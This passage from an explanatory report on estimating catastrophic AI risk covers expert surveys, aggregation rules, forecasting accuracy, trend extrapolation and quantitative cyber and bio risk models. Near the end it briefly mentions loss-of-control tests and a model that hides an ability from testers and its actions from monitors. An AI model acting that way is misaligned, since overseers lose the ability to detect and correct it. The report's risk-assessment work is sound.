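$$o = \left(\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.0136, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o} \approx 1.3\%$$

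The same three answers therefore support a headline of 7% or of 1%. The rules also respond differently when one expert changes her mind:

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 40% | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The mean is the right choice if one expert's account is correct and the assessor has no idea whose. The median protects against a typing error or a misread question, but it ignores the expert who said 20% even if only she knows a decisive fact. The geometric mean of odds gives very low answers a lot of weight, perhaps too much, because a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Specialists haven't settled which rule is best. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the geometric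 mean of odds as a default but concedes that there is a reasonable argument for the simple mean. Assessors who publish every answer let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

### Why two expert panels differ so much

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest survey to rank AI risks against one another, with three Delphi rounds and 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24 and, for each, distributed 100 points across five levels of severity. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

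The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs a standing panel whose estimates are much lower. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 18 figures in the other survey range from more than 30 times to about 70 times the panel's estimate for 2030.

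| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 |
| Participants | 34 to 163 specialists per risk, each in her own field | A standing panel of AI experts, with superforecasters and the public for comparison |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Over 10% of the world's people die within five years |
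| Role of AI | Harm in one of 24 areas of AI risk | AI directly causes the catastrophe |
| Policy | No additional safeguards specific to AI | Whatever the forecaster expects |
| Summary | Mean | Median |
| Result | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks by late 2030 | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |

The definitions differ enormously. Ten per cent of humanity is roughly 800 million people, about 800 times the number of deaths in the MIT survey, and the Institute's question leaves out financial and intangible harm. (Both levels are far above the legal ones, which start at 50 casualties.)

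The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, although medians don't strictly combine this way. That is about fifty times the same panel's estimate for a larger event.

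That comparison also limits how much the definition can explain. Any event with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage also meets the 50-death definition, so the panel should give such an event a probability of no more than about 15% for all AI causes together, whereas Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 21% for a single cause. Intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, or the other differences could explain the remaining gap.

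One of these differences is the use of means. A minority of very worried experts raises a mean much more than a median, as in the example above, where the mean was seven times the median. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can recalculate the medians. The assumption about policy matters less. When the experts instead imagined that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by less than half, from 21.5% to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

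The effect of who takes part is harder to measure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that their participants were not forecasters with a track record. Of the 826 people they invited through channels where they could count replies, 20% completed the survey. The choice of participants can make a large difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups, 22 people in total. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so this is close to the largest gap to be expected. On the 50-death question, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, at 70% against 62%.

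The answer format may also have raised the MIT figures. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put some in every box, and an even split would put 20 on catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues' financial threshold is also ambiguous. The Institute's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 even if AI progresses slowly. Five years at that level would come to $125 billion. Participants should therefore think a catastrophe almost certain if they count the running total as one harm, but not if they picture a single attack. Much of that cybercrime would also happen without AI. A commenter on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the forum post that announced the survey, asks whether experts are reporting a danger that AI has added or one they associate with AI because it is becoming part of everything.

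A reasonable person could therefore believe both results. The definition probably explains most of the gap, but nobody can say exactly how much without asking one group both questions. Readers also can't add up the 24 percentages to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and are likely to happen together. Saeri and colleagues never asked for the combined probability. They also write that a 10% chance would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. In those frameworks, however, 10% is an estimate of frequency, and Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief.

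### A forecast about engineered epidemics

A *conditional estimate* is the probability of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for several in a 2025 study of biological risk. Its paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the participants as 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

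In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3% a year, or about once in 330 years. It rose to 1.5%, or about once in 67 years, if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025.

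An early result on one test isn't enough reason for assessors to use 1.5%, because that estimate covered several abilities and the test doesn't establish the others. The experts may also have imagined a later world with cheaper laboratory equipment and generally better AI, in which case some of the increase comes from those things. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the problem with an election. If the economy tends to be bad after one party wins, the reason may be that voters choose that party when the economy is already bad. Likewise, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't measure how much risk the models themselves add.

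In the uplift trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to o3 and similar models completed the core laboratory tasks about as rarely as novices without them, so a high score on the virology test may be a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed. But people who misjudged when a capability would arrive may also have overestimated or underestimated its effects. Ten years without such an epidemic would be likely at either rate, so waiting won't quickly show which rate is more accurate.

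### How accurate have forecasters been?

In 2022 the Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. They also answered shorter-term questions, 38 of which had outcomes by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

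Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that AI models went on to achieve. For a test of competition mathematics, specialists had assigned 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for a broad test of academic knowledge, and 43.5% and 20.1% for a reading test.

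A single burst of progress could have raised all three scores, which would make the three surprises weak evidence. But forecasters have continued to make the same error. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year, and it counts this among their failures. Its explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This works well for elections but badly in a field that keeps producing unprecedented results.

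An error about the speed of progress doesn't have to cause an equally large error about catastrophe. The Institute also asked its panel to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 assuming particular speeds of progress. The median expert put it at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If these were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the overall risk at 0.31%, and one who gave it a 50% chance would put it at 0.54%, which is less than double. The 1% estimate is the weaker part of this calculation, because nobody has a record of forecasting what happens in such a world.

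### Extending a trend

Assessors can also extrapolate a trend instead of consulting a panel. The best-known trend for AI is in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

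The choice between these two rates greatly affects the forecast. If models can handle 16-hour tasks today, reaching a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) would take about 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and almost two years at the slower one. It is hard to tell from the data which rate to use, because few of the tasks used to measure models are still hard for the newest ones. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above that. AISI's saturated hacking tests caused the same difficulty.

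A change in how AI is measured can also look like a change in AI. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group that forecasts AI development, moved one researcher's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's reasons included data on newly tested models, but also a switch to METR's revised version of the time horizon.

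Even a perfect trend in capability leaves out who uses the capability and what stops them, so an assessor might prefer to extend a trend in actual harm. Harford hopes that people can learn something about larger losses from smaller, observable ones. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often asteroids of a given size arrive. For AI, the blogger titotal objects in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths to fit a trend, and that the trend would only describe today's technology. Small harms would still help predict slightly larger ones of the same kind. For example, past fraud losses are a fair guide to next year's fraud, but they hardly help predict a pandemic.

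### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which language models, instead of people, estimate catastrophic risks. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO reports the median answer from the four models with the highest scores on a general index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

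| AI-caused death of at least 10% of humanity | Dashboard at launch | Median expert, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra). Harford, writing about a month later, reports a figure below 5%. The dashboard also covers epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI at several levels of harm. The level of 100,000 deaths, for instance, can also be met by $220 billion in damage, so these are not forecasts of deaths alone.

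Automation makes it easy to ask hundreds of questions and repeat them whenever the news changes. The case for trusting the answers rests on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting ability, on which a model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that ForecastBench uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorised them. The questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do a week's research in half an hour, but compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches.

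Success on these questions is limited evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe in 2050. About a year earlier, the Institute tested models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its staff expected gradual improvement but still thought the models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The dashboard nevertheless publishes conditional estimates. One is that an AI catastrophe by 2030 becomes 1.42 times as likely if capability in six months is at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. Models, like people, have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Prompting them to adopt the view of people who expect fast progress doesn't help, because they raise every estimate related to AI without working out what would follow from faster progress.

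The four models' forecasts are also not independent of each other. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four have probably learned from much the same text, which may well include published human forecasts. If so, agreement between the dashboard and the expert panel partly reflects copying of those forecasts. The Institute could test this by asking the models similar questions about unfamiliar dangers that have no well-known estimates.

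### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against relying on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no comparable theory relates technology and politics to extinction. Or she can offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust her record, but success at predicting elections gives little reason to trust her on something completely different.

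Their objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts open-weight models takes something away from people who benefit from them, and it owes those people a reason they can examine, which an unexplained number from a forecaster does not provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and because common scoring rules heavily penalize calling an event impossible if it then happens but barely penalize overestimating the probability of a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common rule and about a trillion under another.

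Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of the questions concern events rarer than 1%. An organiser could catch the error by choosing better questions. Suppose she collected 1,000 independent events that each had a true chance of 0.1%. A forecaster who gave each event a 1% chance would expect ten to happen, but only about one would. If the forecaster were right, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 2,000. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but skill at forecasting a thousand other rare events may not make anyone good at forecasting an AI catastrophe.

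In 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and that they object only to forecasts of existential risk. Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable. Their argument is much weaker for forecasts of an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage, because assessors have earlier attacks, test results and insurers' records to work from.

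The usual defence of forecasting is that nobody can avoid it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that a politician who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, only a vaguer one. Numbers let people see how much they disagree and how far new evidence moves them. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another in words, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February. This example is good support for forecasting an event a few weeks away, with armies visibly gathering, but weaker support for forecasts about 2050.

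The reply also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that nobody can be confident a policy raises the risk if the risk can't be estimated.

But a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some limit. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.05%. The three experts who said 0.1%, 1% and 20% all put the chance above that limit, so the government can act without deciding which of them to believe. If the safeguard costs $5 billion a year, the limit is 5%. The mean of their answers (7%) is now above the limit and the median (1%) is below it, so the policy would depend on which of the two the government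 used. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like this, especially if the people who would pay the $5 billion had no say in choosing the experts.

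## How is mixed evidence turned into an estimate?

Most expert panels ask each participant how likely the catastrophe is. Assessors can also split that question into smaller ones, answer some of them from records and test results, ask experts about the rest, and calculate the overall likelihood from the answers. The US Reactor Safety Study did this for nuclear plants in 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

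AI has no agreed version of this procedure. The EU Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, find no consensus on what it means. They compare two leading proposals, one of which comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. (Several SaferAI staff co-wrote the comparison, so "leading" is partly their opinion of their own work.)

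### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's six-step method. Assessors begin by choosing a few scenarios to represent a field of risk. For cyberattacks, there were 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. The team removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favoured attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to help with. Murray and colleagues accept this bias towards familiar dangers because their estimates cover only the next twelve months. The bias would be a bigger problem when estimating the risk of a new kind of catastrophe.

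They then divide each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate:

$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

The chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. If the attacker needs every step, the assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. If either of two routes is enough, and they work independently with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

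Splitting a scenario into small steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a test, but it can leave out some routes to the harm. If assessors ask an expert only whether phishing would get a state-backed group into a network, her answer won't cover the other methods she has seen. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guesses that cybersecurity experts would do better if assessors asked them directly for the yearly risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with engineered epidemics. Assessors could test this by putting both kinds of question to similar groups of experts, about attacks that analysts can later count.

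The next step is to estimate a baseline, the value of every quantity for attackers who get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues take it mainly from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews it. To test the review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of records.

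To estimate what AI changes, the assessors need evidence about the model. Red-teaming, uplift trials and incident reports could all provide it, but Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which cost little to run and work for every new model. Experts then connect the benchmark to the scenario. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop working malware if a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. As in other Delphi studies, the experts can then revise their answers, in this case after a group discussion. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this approach on one step of a six-part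 scenario.

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many times across all the experts. The output is a spread of possible yearly losses.

Multiplying average probabilities gives the wrong answer when steps share a cause. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true figure is 41%, because the same attackers tend to pass both steps. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others, can account for this by including skill as a separate quantity.

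*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks partly because they don't require a history of catastrophes. Without that history, however, an analyst has little to check the experts' probabilities against. Murray and colleagues also point out a shared cause that could outweigh all the others. If testers have failed to bring out a model's full ability, every estimate that uses their results is too low.

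### An example with invented figures

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt two ransomware attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million on average. Five attacks then succeed each year, for an expected loss of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to three per group and the success rate to 8%, twelve attacks succeed and the expected loss rises to $240 million. The marginal risk from AI is the difference, $140 million a year.

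The extra attempts alone would have raised the loss to $150 million, and the higher success rate alone to $160 million. The higher success rate therefore contributes slightly more to the increase, but it may not be the main source of uncertainty about the total. The table changes one input at a time, over a range an assessor might consider plausible, and keeps the others at their values with AI.

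| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 40 to 60 | $192 million to $288 million |
| Attempts per group | 3 | 2 to 4 | $160 million to $320 million |
| Chance of success | 8% | 4% to 16% | $120 million to $480 million |
| Cost per success | $20 million | $5 million to $80 million | $60 million to $960 million |

The estimate depends most on the cost per successful attack, even though AI didn't change that cost. Better records of what past attacks cost would narrow the estimate more than another benchmark would.

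The inputs can also affect one another. If the higher success rate attracted 30 more groups, the loss would be $384 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this link.

The average cost can also obscure rare, catastrophic losses. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $10 million each and the other one costs $1.01 billion. The average is still $20 million. With five successful attacks a year, the chance of at least one billion-dollar attack is about 5%, and with twelve it is about 11%. A regulator concerned about catastrophes needs those percentages more than the expected annual loss of $240 million. In the SaferAI method, experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

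### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios: phishing, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, denial of service, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state. It measures all harm in dollars, although an attack on infrastructure could also kill people.

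The baselines came mostly from data on the previous two or three years, when attackers presumably got little help from AI. To assess AI's abilities, the team used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests skill at deceiving people, which phishing depends on.

The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each scenario required 50 estimates from each specialist, with ranges and reasons, so the nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

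Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025, most of all in phishing. They were higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The main cause of the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

The estimated loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated specialists thought that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack without AI most likely costs $10 million but could cost from $1 million to $200 million. The team's formula gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme, so the average is about $40 million. A simulated specialist then says that AI raises the most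 likely cost to $11 million, with a range of $8 million to $14 million. The average falls by almost three quarters, to $11 million, even though the most likely cost rose by 10%.

Both groups estimated the small-firm scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times theirs. The humans made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked a quantity's baseline and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

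The simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) finds the same pattern on the broader question of existential risk from AI. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among language models and from 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers. Five specialists simulated by one model may therefore be closer to one independent opinion than to five.

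Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use AI without safeguards and that defenders don't respond. These assumptions probably bias the estimates upward, while weak treatment of extreme losses probably biases them downward. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider them useful for comparing risks. Comparisons also need care, because the two falls suggest that a simulated panel may get the direction of a change wrong.

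### When a borrowed baseline works

A baseline is sound if the record covers the same kind of attacker, target and harm as the risk being estimated, if people counted the events consistently, and if little besides AI has changed since. The record of ransomware attacks on small firms comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, though victims often hide attacks and failed attempts rarely become public. If firms have improved their backups since 2023, comparing old and new losses will understate what AI has added.

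The comparison doesn't work when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If none of them try today, multiplying the number of attempts by any factor still gives zero, so an assessor has to estimate the new number directly.

Biological attacks are rare but have happened. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and *reference classes*, which are groups of past events similar enough to supply a starting rate. The choice of class can determine the estimate. An assessor who counts every group that tried to make a biological weapon gets a much higher rate than one who counts only groups that killed many people. The paper shows its author's low, middle and high estimates beside the reviewers', so readers can see where they differ.

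*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies a SaferAI-type equation to biology, multiplying attacks per year, the chance of completing an attack, and casualties per successful attack. It develops only the chance of completion and gives no values for the other two terms, so it produces no expected number of deaths. An assessor could use the result of an uplift trial such as Hong and colleagues' for a laboratory stage, as long as she carries its wide interval through the calculation.

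*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that even very extensive help with information may not substantially raise an attack's overall chance of success while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This is right about the absolute probability but could mislead readers about the relative increase. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing the information stages and a 0.1% chance of then completing the physical ones, so the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance becomes 9 in 10,000. Most attempts would still fail, but the expected deaths per attempt would be nine times as high.

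Loss of control has no obvious baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without the AI system. The marginal risk is therefore the whole risk. Assessors can still estimate parts of it from other evidence. Records of employees who abuse their access show how long somebody with a valid login can go unnoticed and what the damage costs. These records are of little use for estimating how often an AI agent would start such an attack, because an employee, unlike an agent, fears prison, works at human speed, and can't be copied a thousand times.

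*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses simulated failures in place of the missing record of real ones. It describes 20 scenarios in contained environments, each with 20 cases, and tests on 13 models whether a model's risk score predicts how often it fails. If it does, developers could use the score to compare models. To convert the score into a yearly probability, they would also need to know how often such situations arise in real use and how often people intervene in time. The 20 cases in a scenario differ only in surface details, so a model's failure in all of them is much weaker evidence than 20 independent failures would be.

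### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every method so far gives the probability of harm on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an assessor must also allow for the chance that it isn't. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

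Suppose a developer calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did:

$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011$$

The result is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of error. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion but made it no more reliable, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

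Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. Calculation errors are common too. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11% of statistical results flawed. They also cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones are.

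Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far greater than the risk it calculated. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion, so a flawed argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger was greater.

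Some estimates are so low that they would require more confidence than anyone can have that the analysis contains no mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had worked on the safety of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$.

Ord and colleagues agree that, for ordinary probabilities, errors in an argument can make an estimate too high as well as too low. But when an argument gives one in a million, almost any alternative is higher, so the correction matters for a claim that a model is extremely safe and hardly at all for a claimed risk of 10%. A more serious difficulty is that the assessor must choose how high the risk would be if the argument were wrong, usually without evidence. If the assessor above had chosen 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, her answer would have been 101 in a million.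 She should use the risk she would have estimated without the developer's argument, and state it.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. Suppose two arguments each support a risk estimate of one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only one case in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1.1 in a million. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and also that monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. These arguments could fail together, because a model that hides an ability from testers may also hide its actions from monitors.

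### Numbers or words

A figure such as $243.7 million implies knowledge that nobody has. This *false precision* is a good reason to round estimates and publish ranges. Some people take it as a reason to use words instead of numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that numerical methods aren't always feasible or appropriate, and describes a compromise in which assessors attach numbers to verbal categories. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands in a similar way in their risk assessment.

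Words can hide disagreement, since a "low" probability may mean 1 in 10 to one person and 1 in 10,000 to another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) avoids this by using British intelligence analysts' scale, on which "likely or probable" means roughly 55% to 75%. It judges that more conflict between lesser powers is likely to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. But this rating covers only the chance of an increase, not its size, so it could apply equally to a 1% rise or a tenfold one.

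Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. On the same scale, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%. If an attack needs three steps, and each is unlikely to succeed even if the earlier ones do, the whole attack has about a 2% to 4% chance of succeeding. A committee working with words could easily call the whole attack "unlikely" too and overestimate its probability roughly tenfold.

Numbers seem better wherever assessors multiply steps, compare risks or check a result against a limit, provided they publish the range and assumptions behind each number. Where they can't defend even a hundredfold range, describing the scenario is more honest than giving a figure. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Murray and colleagues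 expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see, although better models and new defences will be arriving at the same time. If the firms see no increase, the team can look for the wrong input.

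## How do assessors decide when the evidence is thin?

Security firms may need a year or more to find out whether a prediction about ransomware was right, but a developer has to decide much sooner whether to release a finished model. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments and companies that act early may impose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be unprotected when harm occurs.

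### Acting early or waiting

Early action makes most sense when nobody can undo a mistake. A developer that delays a model can still release it later, but it can't take back the weights once it has published them. Safeguards also take time to build. If a company starts work on a filter for biological questions only after somebody proves that its model is dangerous, customers will have the dangerous model until the filter is ready. For the worst harms, proof might not come until the catastrophe happens.

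Precaution can also harm people, although it is harder to identify who they are. If a restriction keeps a hospital from getting a model that would have found the weaknesses in its network, and criminals then break in through one of them, few people will blame the restriction. A measure based on poor evidence may target the wrong thing and stay in force for years because laws are hard to repeal. False alarms make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Precaution can also keep the evidence thin when it limits use, because developers learn a lot from how people use a model.

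A delay is easier to justify if the developer learns something from it. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its model would cause $20 billion of damage, and each month of delay costs users $200 million in lost benefits. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of $1 billion. Three more months of testing would cost users $600 million. If the tests would catch the danger 80% of the time, the expected damage falls to $200 million, the total is $800 million, and the delay is worthwhile. If they would catch it only 40% of the time, the total is $1.2 billion and the developer should release now. (This leaves out false alarms and the benefits lost if the developer withholds the model for good.)

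The answer also depends on the 5%, which is a guess. At 3%, even the better tests would not be worth the wait.

### Who has to prove what

Developers and regulators rarely do this calculation, because they seldom trust the inputs. They use simpler rules, which differ mainly in who has to prove their case.

| Rule | Who bears the burden of proof | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
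| Capability threshold | Whoever says the model is dangerous | The model counts as below the threshold |
| Safety margin | Whoever says the model is dangerous, but with less to prove | A model close to the limit counts as over it |
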